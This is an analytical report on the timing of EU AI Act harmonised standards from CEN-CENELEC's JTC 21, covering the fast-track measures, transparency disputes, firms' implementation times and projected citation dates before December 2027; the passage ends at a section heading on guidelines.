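The technical boards met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted two exceptional measures intended to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes both measures.

The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group, limited to experts already active in the committee, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The responsible working group would receive each finished draft "for information and final comments" before it went to public enquiry as usual. The fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS.

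The other measure, which EN 18286 did not use, was to skip the formal vote. Committees could already do this when they had accepted no technical changes. The AI measure is unusual because JTC 21 is to address the comments in the next version of the standard, which it starts work on straight after publication.

The drafting group is meant to shorten the writing, which took up most of the 29 months before the enquiry for EN 18286. Skipping the vote can save only a few months at the end, so the drafting group is probably more important for speed. It also has a greater effect on who decides what a standard contains.

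### The objections and the reply

CMS reported that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Some drafters of the standards thought the faster process was likely to seriously harm standardisation. ETUC also reported concerns among experts in the working groups, which the chair of JTC 21 took into account in a plan for carrying out the measures.

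A voluntary standard gets much of its authority from consensus. Under the normal procedure, an expert from a consumer group can argue for a different bias test while the working group is still writing the text. If a drafting group writes it instead, that expert may not see the clause until it is nearly finished. Limiting the drafting group to experts who are already active is a sensible way to work faster, but it may favour organisations that can pay someone to spend much of their time on standards.

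CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests in European standardisation. They also said the working groups would still see every draft and the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders.

This reply is more convincing about access to the draft than about influence over it. People can still read the draft and comment on it, but if CEN and CENELEC use the shortcut, no comment from the enquiry will change the version that firms first have to work with. A national body that finds a serious fault can only vote against the whole draft or accept it and wait for the revision. If enough countries vote against it, CEN and CENELEC can't use the shortcut and lose the time it would have saved.

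Firms that build their tests around the first version of a fast-tracked standard also risk having to redo them for the next one. CMS advised its clients to expect late changes and early revisions of these standards, and to concentrate on work that would remain useful in any case, such as data governance and bias testing.

The argument for the measures is that without them, firms might have had to comply with the Act with no standard to follow, and each would have made its own choices about bias and data quality with no public comment. The compromise seems reasonable judging by EN 18286, whose committee corrected the text and held a vote within 20 weeks. This would be harder with a draft that attracts hundreds of objections.

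### The Ombudsman's inquiry into transparency

The dispute over who writes the standards began before these measures. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, an NGO that studies lobbying, found that of 143 members of JTC 21, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%, while 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025).

The Commission later cited a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. This result may differ from the NGO's partly because the two counts treat consultants differently. If the 24 consultants in the NGO's count were classed as independent experts, the companies' share would be 38%. Outsiders cannot easily check which figure is right, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body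 that appointed each expert. The code of conduct of CEN and CENELEC also restricts what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation.

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott*, so the public should know who drafts them. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, make consultants disclose their clients, and apply rules on balance like those for its own expert groups.

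The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had already called transparency a key principle for standards organisations. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the public has no overriding right to see drafts and minutes. It also warned that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude firms that develop AI and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

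The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had ruled on access to finished standards but not to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

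In a decision dated 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). According to the case summary in the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested several ways to do so.

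The decision supports the Commission on the legality of the process and the NGO on the value of greater openness. It does not settle whether the October measures were wise, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and the inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct.

Openness also matters to people who have to plan around a deadline. Smith writes that, until the first drafts went out for public comment, people needed access to committee meetings, or had to piece together minutes and draft work programmes, to get a clear picture of progress. CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" to the Commission in September 2024. A firm that knew then how far along each draft was could have started its own risk assessment and testing more than a year before the first enquiry opened.

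## How long firms need once a standard exists

A medium-sized software firm can reasonably plan on a year to implement a new standard, although there is little evidence for that figure. A provider that needs a certificate from a notified body may take two years or longer.

### From the standard to a compliant product

A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants has to do roughly the following when a new standard appears:

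1. Buy and read the standard, and work out which clauses apply to its product.
2. Compare those clauses with its present practice.
3. Change the design and the data processes, for example by collecting test data on groups of applicants that its existing data barely cover.
4. Build the records, which include written procedures and the technical documentation.
5. Test the software against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance.
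6. Run the software and the new procedures long enough to produce evidence that they work.
7. Assess conformity, alone or with a notified body.
8. Sign the declaration of conformity, add the CE marking, register the system in the EU's database and start selling.

The firm can write its records while it changes the design. Early tests usually lead to more changes, but the final tests have to come after the last significant change, because results for an earlier version prove little about the one on sale. Hiring more people does little to speed up gathering evidence, because some procedures, such as the one for complaints, produce no records until somebody uses them.

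Article 60 of the AI Act lets a firm with a new high-risk system gather some of this evidence before sale by testing the system in real conditions, normally for up to six months.

Some of the work must wait for the standard's final text, which the firm needs to confirm the test methods and to show, clause by clause, which requirements it has met. It can claim the presumption of conformity only after the standard is cited. Other documents may also arrive late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan that providers need for monitoring their systems after sale. This deadline is three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The template is voluntary, so a firm can write its own plan sooner.

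### The evidence for 12 months

The most detailed evidence comes from Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*. They interviewed 23 organisations with between 5 and about 4,000 staff, in fields such as healthcare, finance, manufacturing and education. Most considered the original deadline of August 2026 impractical. They estimated that it typically takes 12 months, even with outside help, to comply with a single technical standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

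Organisations with experience of similar digital laws said that implementation often took more than 12 months because of uncertainty about unpublished standards, a shortage of money and staff, and competing business priorities. Publishing the standards would remove only the first of these causes.

These figures are estimates from interviews, and the study did not time any firm from buying a standard to finishing an assessment. *European AI Standards* does not break down the answers. A shorter account of the same study, *Making digital regulation work*, puts the time for one standard at 6 to 12 months. The sample also includes defence companies, which are largely exempt from the Act.

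The researchers and the organisations they interviewed had an interest in the result. Kilian is on the board of the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, and runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems. Ebel also worked for CertifAI, and Jäck worked for the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an investment firm. The organisations would have to pay for compliance, so they had a reason to give high estimates.

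Firms can also implement several standards at once, and may be able to use the same test data or risk assessment for more than one, so multiplying the estimate for one standard by the roughly 35 documents JTC 21 was planning at the time wouldn't give a reliable total. Kilian and colleagues expected the full set to take longer than a single standard, which seems right, but they had no basis for saying how much longer.

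The firms interviewed wanted a transition period of at least two years. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, asked in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* for a 24-month postponement of the high-risk requirements. Its members would benefit from a delay, so the request is weak evidence of how long compliance takes. The EU eventually postponed the requirements by 16 months for the sensitive uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products.

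Previous experience with regulation probably shortens the work. In the interviews by Kilian and colleagues, some firms that already followed medical device rules were more confident of meeting the deadline, while education companies had trouble interpreting the standards. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a study Kilian also worked on, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop. In it, however, the head of compliance at Tiplu, a healthcare software firm, said that experience with medical devices and machinery could in theory carry over, but that firms were facing the same questions again.

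### Transition periods for new editions

Certified firms usually get much longer than a year to move to a new edition of a standard. After ISO and IEC revised ISO/IEC 27001 in October 2022, certified firms had until 31 October 2025, three years, to switch. Firms certified to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also had three years to move to its 2015 edition. ISO launched the next edition in September 2026 (Wright, 2026, *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard*). Another three-year transition would last until September 2029.

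These transition periods are a poor measure of the work involved. A certificate normally lasts three years, so a three-year transition lets each firm switch at an audit it would have had anyway. The changes can also be modest. Only 11 of the 93 security controls in the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 were new.

A firm adopting its first standard has more to do than one updating an existing certificate, but it does not have to wait for the next audit. Delay also affects the two differently, because the old certificate remains valid during a transition, whereas a provider with a new high-risk system cannot lawfully sell it until it complies.

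### Example: a recruitment software provider

Suppose the provider of the ranking software has 120 staff, one product and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but no quality management system for AI, and decides to follow all of EN 18286. The lengths in the table are assumptions chosen to match the interviewees' estimate of 12 months, so they illustrate that estimate but don't confirm it.

| Work | Length | Timing |
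|---|---|---|
| Read the standard and compare it with present practice | 2 months | Months 1 and 2 |
| Change the design and data processes | 4 months | Months 3 to 6 |
| Write the procedures and technical documentation | 4 months | Months 3 to 6 |
| Test the changed software | 2 months | Months 7 and 8 |
| Run the software and procedures, then review them | 3 months | Months 9 to 11 |
| Assess conformity, sign the declaration and register | 1 month | Month 12 |
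| **Total** | **16 months if done in sequence** | **12 months with overlap** |

If the firm started on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited EN 18286, it would finish in mid-October 2027, seven weeks before the duties apply.

A firm that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 could save some time in meeting EN 18286. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a webinar for the British standards body BSI, judged that the two standards overlap heavily on leadership, planning, staff and internal review. The overlap is weakest on product work such as testing, data management and reporting serious incidents, so the firm would save more time on procedures than on tests. The webinar gave no estimate of how much time the overlap would save. BSI sells certification, so it has an interest in firms adopting these standards.

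The firm can assess its own product. Recruitment software comes under point 4 of the Act's Annex III, and Article 43(2) prescribes self-assessment for points 2 to 8, whether or not any standards exist. The preamble to the 2026 amendment confirms that, of the uses in Annex III, notified bodies, which carry out third-party assessments, currently deal only with biometric systems. One slide in the BSI webinar said that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI would need a third-party assessment. That is wrong for recruitment software, and a firm that relied on it could spend months looking for a certificate it doesn't need.

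The 12 months do not include time to adapt to the standards that are still missing. EN 18286 covers only quality management, so for now the firm has to choose its own metric for bias and defend it. If a later standard on bias uses a different metric, a firm that wants to follow it may have to repeat the tests, the evidence period and the assessment. That would take another six months (2 + 3 + 1), plus the time to read the new standard and change the software.

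### When missing standards make a notified body compulsory

Article 43(1) has a stricter rule for biometric systems. These include remote identification (such as finding a face in a crowd), the sorting of people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition. Their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. They must use a notified body if:

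- neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist;
- they have not applied the harmonised standard, or have applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist, but they have not applied them;
- the Commission has restricted the citation of a standard, in which case the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

Even with EN 18286 cited, a provider cannot yet choose to go without a notified body, however good its quality management system is. It will have that choice under Article 43(1) only once standards or common specifications are available for requirements such as risk management, data and human oversight, which EN 18286 does not cover.

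Another hypothetical firm with 120 staff sells call-centre software that infers customers' emotions from their voices. Its first 11 months could be the same as the recruitment firm's. It would then submit its work to a notified body, which examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. According to Naderi and colleagues, the body can ask for more evidence or tests, and must carry out its own tests if the firm's do not satisfy it.

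There is no record yet of how long an assessment takes under the AI Act. If it takes 13 to 24 months, as is usual for medical devices, the firm would need 24 to 35 months in total, including the other 11 months. An AI assessment may be faster because assessors have no clinical evidence to examine. But they would be new to the work and, without standards, would have to judge each of the provider's metrics for themselves. Even if they took only six months, the total would be 17 months.

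A late standard can therefore reduce a biometric provider's margin in two ways. The provider waits longer for a text it can rely on, and the alternative route takes 5 to 23 months longer than the 12 months in the recruitment example.

The provider also has to choose a route before it knows whether the standards will arrive. If certification takes 13 months, the provider would need to submit its documents by 2 November 2026 to get a certificate by 2 December 2027. A provider that waits for the standards could save months if they arrive soon. If they don't, it may have neither a certificate nor the right to assess itself.

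The 2026 amendment reduced this problem for AI in regulated products. The European Union now lets many notified bodies that work under the relevant product laws also assess the AI requirements, if authorities have already checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Biometric software has no comparable group of existing notified bodies.

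### Whether firms can start before citation

Kilian and colleagues expected the standards to be cited in early 2026 and calculated that firms would then have only six to eight months before the original deadline. This calculation assumes that firms start work only when the standards are cited. Firms do have reasons to wait, mainly because drafts change.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that the January 2026 working draft of the standard prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The version on public sale by July, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is titled "Part 1: Logging", so the committee seems to have narrowed its scope. A firm that had organised its human oversight around the January draft would have to find out where those clauses had gone and whether they had changed.

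Most firms could not have seen the January draft. In early 2026, EN 18286 was the only main AI Act standard whose draft had been through public enquiry, and the other drafts were confidential. By July, CEN's draft on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282* (2026), was also on public sale.

Firms may also have to pay for the standards themselves. Kilian and colleagues put the usual price at €100 to €300 each, so a set of 35 would cost €3,500 to €10,500. They expected the final standards to be free, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public must have free access to harmonised standards. That ruling concerned standards already in legal force, so it may not give firms free access to drafts. The price is small compared with the cost of staff, but a firm that buys a draft may have to pay again for the final text.

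Relying on a published standard before it is cited carries some risk. For example, the restrictions on EN 18031 removed the option of self-assessment for makers of payment terminals.

The case for starting early is that the Act already sets out what firms have to achieve. Nannini and colleagues point out that the legal requirements are fixed even while the standards are changing, and they work out from each requirement what any standard on it would have to cover. For example, a standard on human oversight would have to cover software that takes many steps without asking a person for approval.

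The EU amended the Act three months after their paper appeared, so the law was less fixed than they suggested. But the amendment mostly changed dates, exemptions and paperwork. It left the main requirements on risk management, testing and human oversight in place, so preparing for them would still be useful.

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tested what a provider can do without harmonised standards. They rebuilt the emotion recognition software from an interactive art installation and assessed it with a published questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. In their first assessment, they found that the data contained too little information on race and age to check whether the software was fair. They switched to better-labelled data, then found and corrected further problems with documentation, testing and consistency.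 The new version was more accurate and met the questionnaire's criteria for reliability and fairness.

A provider would probably need such data under any version of the standards. The team did not have time in the experiment to assess other areas it had rated as medium risk, and it concluded that the questionnaire could not replace harmonised standards. Emotion recognition is a biometric use, so a provider in the team's position could not rely on self-assessment under Article 43(1).

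Kilian and colleagues found that in mid-2023, a year before the final Act was published, growing start-ups in several high-risk industries had begun to prepare for the expected standards. The 2026 amendment has since removed one legal obstacle to such work by allowing providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This rule already applies, so firms can prepare before the high-risk duties begin.

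In the recruitment example, an early start could save up to four months. Suppose the firm uses the enquiry draft to check its practice, change the design and write its procedures. Once the final text is available, the firm needs one month to compare it with the draft, one month for corrections and six months for tests, evidence and assessment, so it finishes in eight months instead of 12. If the committee has changed a metric and the corrections take three months, the firm finishes in ten months and saves two.

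Firms can start most of the work before a standard is cited, because collecting test data, listing risks and recording design decisions are useful under almost any version of it. Citation matters most for biometric providers, who cannot assess themselves without it.

### Small firms

The EU counts firms with fewer than 250 staff and finances below certain limits as small or medium-sized, so the recruitment provider with 120 staff could be one of them. Compliance is harder for a firm with 12 staff. Companies told Kilian and colleagues that they expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff and 10% to 20% of founders' or managers' time on complying with standards. This is a heavy burden for a firm with fewer than 20 employees.

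A very small firm may also take longer because the same few people have to change the software, write the records and run the tests. The work in the recruitment example would take 16 months instead of 12 if none of it could overlap. A small firm may have simpler procedures to write, but it is less likely to have someone who has worked with a standard before.

The 2026 amendment lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act reserved for firms with fewer than ten staff. They can also submit technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, but the Commission has to create the form first. If the form halved the time needed for records, the 16 months would become 14.

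Simpler paperwork does not reduce the amount of testing. A firm with 12 staff needs as many test cases as a large company to show with the same confidence that its software treats older and younger applicants alike. If it builds on another company's AI model, it also needs information from that supplier, and the two companies must set out the details in a written agreement.

Outside help may be expensive or late. A small legal technology firm interviewed for Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* said it could not easily afford lawyers to explain how the EU's digital laws overlap. Each member state has until 2 August 2027 to open a mandatory regulatory sandbox, where firms can develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. A firm that waited for its national sandbox to open might have only four months before the first high-risk duties apply.

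Starting compliance work from a draft standard is riskier for small firms because they have less money to redo it if the final text differs. A small firm could reasonably start with test data and a record of its design decisions, then wait for the final text before writing detailed procedures or paying for certification.

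## Estimating whether the standards will arrive in time for December 2027

If the next two AI Act standards move as fast as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite them on about 21 April 2027, just over seven months before the first high-risk duties begin on 2 December. A firm that then needs a year to implement them would finish more than four months late. Most of the other drafts are further behind, and some will probably have no legal effect when the duties begin.

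A planner can make this estimate from the date each draft went to public enquiry, an assumed time from enquiry to citation, and an implementation time, and can redo it whenever a draft advances.

### Where the unfinished drafts stand

In December 2025, prEN 18229 had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 has since divided this material into five parts. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list for Luxembourg's standards users, had separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight. The transparency part is now numbered prEN 18229-2, although DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, still gives that number the title "Accuracy and robustness". DIN's separate projects on accuracy and robustness began on 4 August 2026, and neither lists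 a draft.

That makes ten unfinished drafts:

| Subject | Draft | Enquiry opened | Twelve-week vote ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 7 May 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 7 May 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 28 May 2026 | 20 August 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Probably 30 July 2026 | 22 October 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Probably around 1 October 2026 | Late December 2026 |
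| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Probably around 1 December 2026 | Late February 2027 |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | No known date | |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | No known date | |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | No known date | |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | No known date | |

The first three dates come from CEN's records, including *AI Risk Management* and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). National dates can differ. SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026) shows that Finland's consultation opened on 10 May, three days after CEN's, and closed on 9 July, three weeks before the European vote was due to end.

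The other dates are inferences from national editions. BSI dated its edition of the cybersecurity draft 7 May, the day CEN's enquiry opened. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which contains the human oversight draft, is dated 30 July. DIN released the human oversight draft on 7 August as a September edition, so its edition dates are about a month later than the release. The German edition of CEN's draft on bias is dated November 2026, and that of the transparency draft is dated January 2027.

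At least three of the votes should have closed by the end of August, but CEN's records for these drafts don't show the results. For planning purposes, a positive result is therefore still an assumption.

### Projecting the citation dates

EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to citation. That period includes a formal vote, which CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* confirms. For risk management, the calculation is:

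7 May 2026 + 349 days = 21 April 2027

There are 225 days, or 7.4 months, between that date and 2 December 2027. Subtracting the implementation time gives the margin. The table shows this margin for every draft with a known or probable enquiry date, using implementation times of 6, 12 and 18 months.

| Subject | Projected citation | Months left | Margin at 6 months | Margin at 12 months | Margin at 18 months |
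|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 21 April 2027 | 7.4 | +1.4 | −4.6 | −10.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 21 April 2027 | 7.4 | +1.4 | −4.6 | −10.6 |
| Logging | 12 May 2027 | 6.7 | +0.7 | −5.3 | −11.3 |
| Human oversight | 14 July 2027 | 4.6 | −1.4 | −7.4 | −13.4 |
| Bias | 15 September 2027 | 2.6 | −3.4 | −9.4 | −15.4 |
| Transparency | 15 November 2027 | 0.6 | −5.4 | −11.4 | −17.4 |

Firms estimated in interviews that they would need twelve months, which makes every margin negative. Six months would be enough for a firm that had already done much of the work. A very small firm, or one whose notified body takes half a year, might need close to eighteen months.

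Firms have more time to comply if they start when a standard is published instead of waiting for the Commission to cite it. EN 18286 came out 83 days before its citation, and at the same pace the risk management standard would come out on 28 January 2027. The recruitment software firm in the earlier example needed eight months from the final text if it had prepared with the enquiry draft. It would meet the risk management standard on 28 September, nine weeks before the duties begin, and the human oversight standard on 22 December, three weeks after they begin.

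The same 349 days also give the latest date on which an enquiry could have opened:

| Time firms need between citation and 2 December 2027 | Latest opening of the enquiry |
|---|---|
| None | 18 December 2026 |
| 6 months | 18 June 2026 |
| 12 months | 18 December 2025 |
| 18 months | 18 June 2025 |

Only EN 18286 went to enquiry early enough to give firms 12 months to prepare before the duties begin in December 2027. The standards on data quality, conformity assessment, accuracy and robustness would have to go to enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite them by the day the duties begin.

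### Changing the assumptions

The next table varies one assumption at a time for the risk management standard.

| Assumption | Citation | Months left | Margin at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pace as EN 18286 | 21 April 2027 | 7.4 | −4.6 |
| CEN publishes on its planned date, 30 March 2027 | 21 June 2027 | 5.4 | −6.6 |
| The Commission takes 169 days to cite, as for EN 18031 | 16 July 2027 | 4.6 | −7.4 |
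| The Commission takes 0.7 years, the 2026 average | 11 October 2027 | 1.7 | −10.3 |
| The draft fails its enquiry | 15 December 2027 | −0.4 | −12.4 |

CEN's planned dates can be too early or too late. The formal vote on EN 18286 closed 174 days before its due date, so the risk management standard could also come out before 30 March. CEN plans to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027, which would put citation on 21 August if the Commission again took 83 days. It plans to publish the cybersecurity standard on 12 January, slightly earlier than the projection.

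If the draft failed its enquiry, the committee might spend 13 weeks rewriting it and another 21 weeks preparing and holding a second enquiry. That 34-week delay would leave firms without a cited standard on risk management when the duties began.

**Skipping the formal vote** could save up to 140 days, but most of that saving is already gone for the earliest drafts. With the full saving, CEN would have published the risk management standard on 10 September 2026 and the logging standard on 1 October. Neither was out by 21 October, according to the European Parliament. If CEN and CENELEC decided in mid-December to publish the risk management standard without a vote, it would come out at about the same time as in the main projection.

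The shortcut could still help the later drafts. It would bring forward citation of the bias standard from 15 September to 28 April 2027, and of the transparency standard from 15 November to 28 June. But people disagree about what to measure for bias, so saving four and a half months may not justify leaving corrections to the next version.

**A restricted citation** would leave the date unchanged but make the standard less useful. The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to CEN. CEN's cybersecurity draft lets providers use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify those measures in their documentation. The Commission could object to leaving these choices to providers, as it objected to the optional passwords in EN 18031. A restriction on the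 risk management standard is less likely because Commission staff saw that draft before the enquiry.

If the Commission did restrict it on 21 April 2027, the recruitment firm might have to change its criteria and repeat its tests, evidence period and assessment, which would take six months, until 21 October. A provider of biometric software would need a notified body for the restricted part. If certification took 13 to 24 months, as is usual for medical devices, the provider would get its certificate between May 2028 and April 2029.

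A draft that has not reached enquiry has little chance of helping firms by December 2027. If the data quality draft went to enquiry on 1 March 2027, the Commission would cite it on 13 February 2028, more than two months after the duties begin. If skipping the formal vote saved the full 140 days, the Commission would cite it on 26 September 2027, leaving firms just over two months to prepare.

Standards for accuracy and robustness could take longer. The German project for transparency began on 9 September 2025, about 15 months before the transparency draft will probably go to enquiry. If accuracy and robustness take as long from project start to enquiry, they would reach enquiry in late October 2027 and citation in October 2028. They may well be quicker, since the committee had been preparing a joint text on both subjects for an enquiry in February 2026.

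All these dates also assume that the Commission extends or replaces its standardisation request, M/613, which expires on 28 February 2027. At EN 18286's pace, CEN would publish the logging standard on 18 February, ten days before the request expires, and the human oversight standard on 22 April, after it expires. CEN's planned dates for the risk management and logging standards are also after the expiry date. An extension seems likely because the Commission wants these standards, but preparing it would take time. The last replacement took 160 days from the dated draft to adoption.

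### How far past calendars slipped

ETUC's December 2025 newsletter gave expected enquiry dates for several drafts. The delay for each draft runs from its expected date to the actual enquiry, or to 5 December 2026 if no enquiry is known.

| Subject | Expected enquiry | Actual enquiry | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 23 January 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 125 days |
| Human oversight | 23 January 2026 | Probably 30 July 2026 | 188 days |
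| Transparency | 23 January 2026 | Probably around 1 December 2026 | About 312 days |
| Accuracy and robustness | 11 February 2026 | None known | At least 297 days |
| Conformity assessment | By the end of February 2026 | None known | At least 280 days |

A forecast for logging made less than two months ahead was wrong by more than four months, and the other subjects slipped further. Splitting prEN 18229 probably let logging go ahead while the committee kept working on the rest. But a planner who tracked only prEN 18229-1 would record a slip of 125 days and miss the longer delays to the subjects that were moved out of it.

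Earlier schedules had also slipped. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported in April that the drafts should go to consultation one after another over the summer, but the first requested draft went out on 30 October. Measured against the due dates in CEN's records, the risk management draft reached enquiry 449 days late, the logging draft 470 days late and the cybersecurity draft 253 days late.

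Part of this delay came after the drafting was finished. The working group aimed to finish the risk management draft by mid-December 2025 and finished it that month, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). It then sent the text to the Commission, and in February a revised scope was still awaiting approval. The enquiry opened on 7 May, at least 127 days after the draft was ready. By contrast, EN 18286 went to enquiry 16 days after the working group agreed on it. A planner should therefore allow about four months between a finished draft and its enquiry, unless the Commission has already reviewed the text.

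EN 18286 moved faster than CEN's schedule after its enquiry, so it makes sense to add slippage only to drafts that have not reached enquiry. If JTC 21 announced an enquiry on data quality for 15 January 2027, a slip of 125 days, the smallest in the table, would move the opening to 20 May 2027 and citation to 3 May 2028.

### Why the last standard matters more than the average

The six drafts in the projection would gain legal effect an average of 4.9 months before the duties begin, but a provider that needs all six would have only 17 days between the last one gaining legal effect and the start of the duties. Four more standards have no known enquiry date.

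How much this matters depends on the provider. The recruitment software firm can use each standard as it arrives and justify its own methods for the rest. A provider of biometric software still needs a notified body even if the robustness standard is the only one missing, unless common specifications cover robustness.

The risk management draft and CEN's logging draft have normative (mandatory) references to each other. The logging draft also has normative references to EN 18286 and to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging. A serious objection to the risk management draft could therefore delay the logging standard too, or force the committee to remove the logging draft's reference to risk management.

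The risk management draft's reference to prEN 18229-1 is already out of date because it uses the old title, which included transparency and human oversight. If the committee corrects this by naming all three new parts, firms will need the transparency standard to apply the risk management standard in full. On the projection above, CEN would not publish the transparency standard until 24 August 2027. The cybersecurity draft has no normative references, so it can advance alone, although its introduction recommends using it with the other AI Act standards.

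The complete set of standards is much less likely to be on time than any one standard in it. Suppose each of the ten unfinished standards had a 90% chance of arriving in time. If the chances were independent, the probability of all ten arriving in time would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. They are not independent, because the same committee writes the standards and the same Commission staff review them, so the true figure would probably lie between 35% and 90%. But 90% is far too high for the drafts that have not reached enquiry.

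### Signs that the schedule is slipping

Outsiders cannot see the committee's meeting papers, but they can follow most of these signs for free.

| Sign | Where to look | What would show a delay |
|---|---|---|
| No formal vote | CEN's project records | No vote closing by 17 December 2026 for risk management and cybersecurity, or by 7 January 2027 for logging |
| A draft splits or changes scope | Project pages of national bodies such as DIN | New part numbers, or a title that no longer matches the description |
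| A finished draft does not go to enquiry | ETUC's newsletter and CEN's records | A gap of more than four months |
| Too few people to write the text | ETUC's newsletter | Appeals for contributions, as for the dataset draft in December 2025 |
| A second enquiry | CEN's records and national consultation pages | A revised draft with a new 12-week vote |
| No extension of M/613 | The Commission's register of standardisation requests | No new end date or request by February 2027 |
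| A published standard without citation | The Official Journal | More than 83 days since publication |

The formal vote is the most useful short-term sign. Since a ballot lasts at least four weeks, the vote on the risk management standard had to open by 19 November 2026 to keep pace with EN 18286. If CEN's record shows no vote by then and the committee has not chosen the shortcut, the standard is already behind the projection.

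DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a comment period on prEN 18228 from 11 September to 11 November 2026, well after the European vote should have closed. This is probably a consultation on the German translation rather than a second enquiry. The translation of CEN's draft of EN 18286 was also open for comment until 20 April 2026, three months after the enquiry on that draft had closed, and the standard went to its formal vote without a second enquiry.

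### What EN 18286 can tell planners about the other standards

For EN 18286, JTC 21, the national bodies and the Commission completed everything after the start of the enquiry in 349 days, including a formal vote. About a year is therefore a realistic projection for those steps if a draft meets no serious opposition. The standard is much weaker evidence of how long drafting takes, because its subject was easier than most, and it provides no evidence of how much the times vary.

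The 349 days EN 18286 took are weak evidence of how long the ten unfinished standards will take. Suppose EN 18286 were a random choice from all 11, and that they were similar. It would be equally likely to have any rank from fastest to slowest, so the chance that none of the other ten took longer than 349 days would be 1 in 11, or 9%. Even 9% looks too high, because EN 18286 was the first to reach enquiry and had no normative references to wait for.

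Some of the other standards could be faster, because the new rules shorten the formal vote and the Commission's checks before each enquiry should leave fewer problems to fix at the end. But the Commission would receive the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging within three weeks of each other in early 2027, and it may not be able to review three as quickly as it reviewed one.

The 349-day interval is probably most reliable for the cybersecurity standard, which can advance without the other drafts and which the working group had already rewritten to meet the Commission's objections. It is more likely to be too short for the risk management and bias standards, where national bodies have more to disagree about. When the Commission cites a second AI Act standard, planners can compare the two intervals, and the longer one would be the safer basis for estimating the rest.

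## What lawmakers can do when standards will be late

Many firms will probably get the AI Act standards too late to prepare for December 2027. Lawmakers have five main options when standards will be late, and the EU has used or considered all of them for AI.

| Option | Time needed | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the date, with guidelines or lenient enforcement | The draft guidelines on high-risk AI came 106 days after the final version was due | No |
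| Set a later fixed date | 250 days for the 2026 amendment | Only from standards cited by then |
| Tie the date to the standards | A similar amendment, then a Commission decision and 6 or 12 months | Only from standards cited by then |
| Adopt common specifications | No AI example yet | Yes |
| Use a code of practice | 283 days for general-purpose AI | No |

### Keep the date and rely on guidelines

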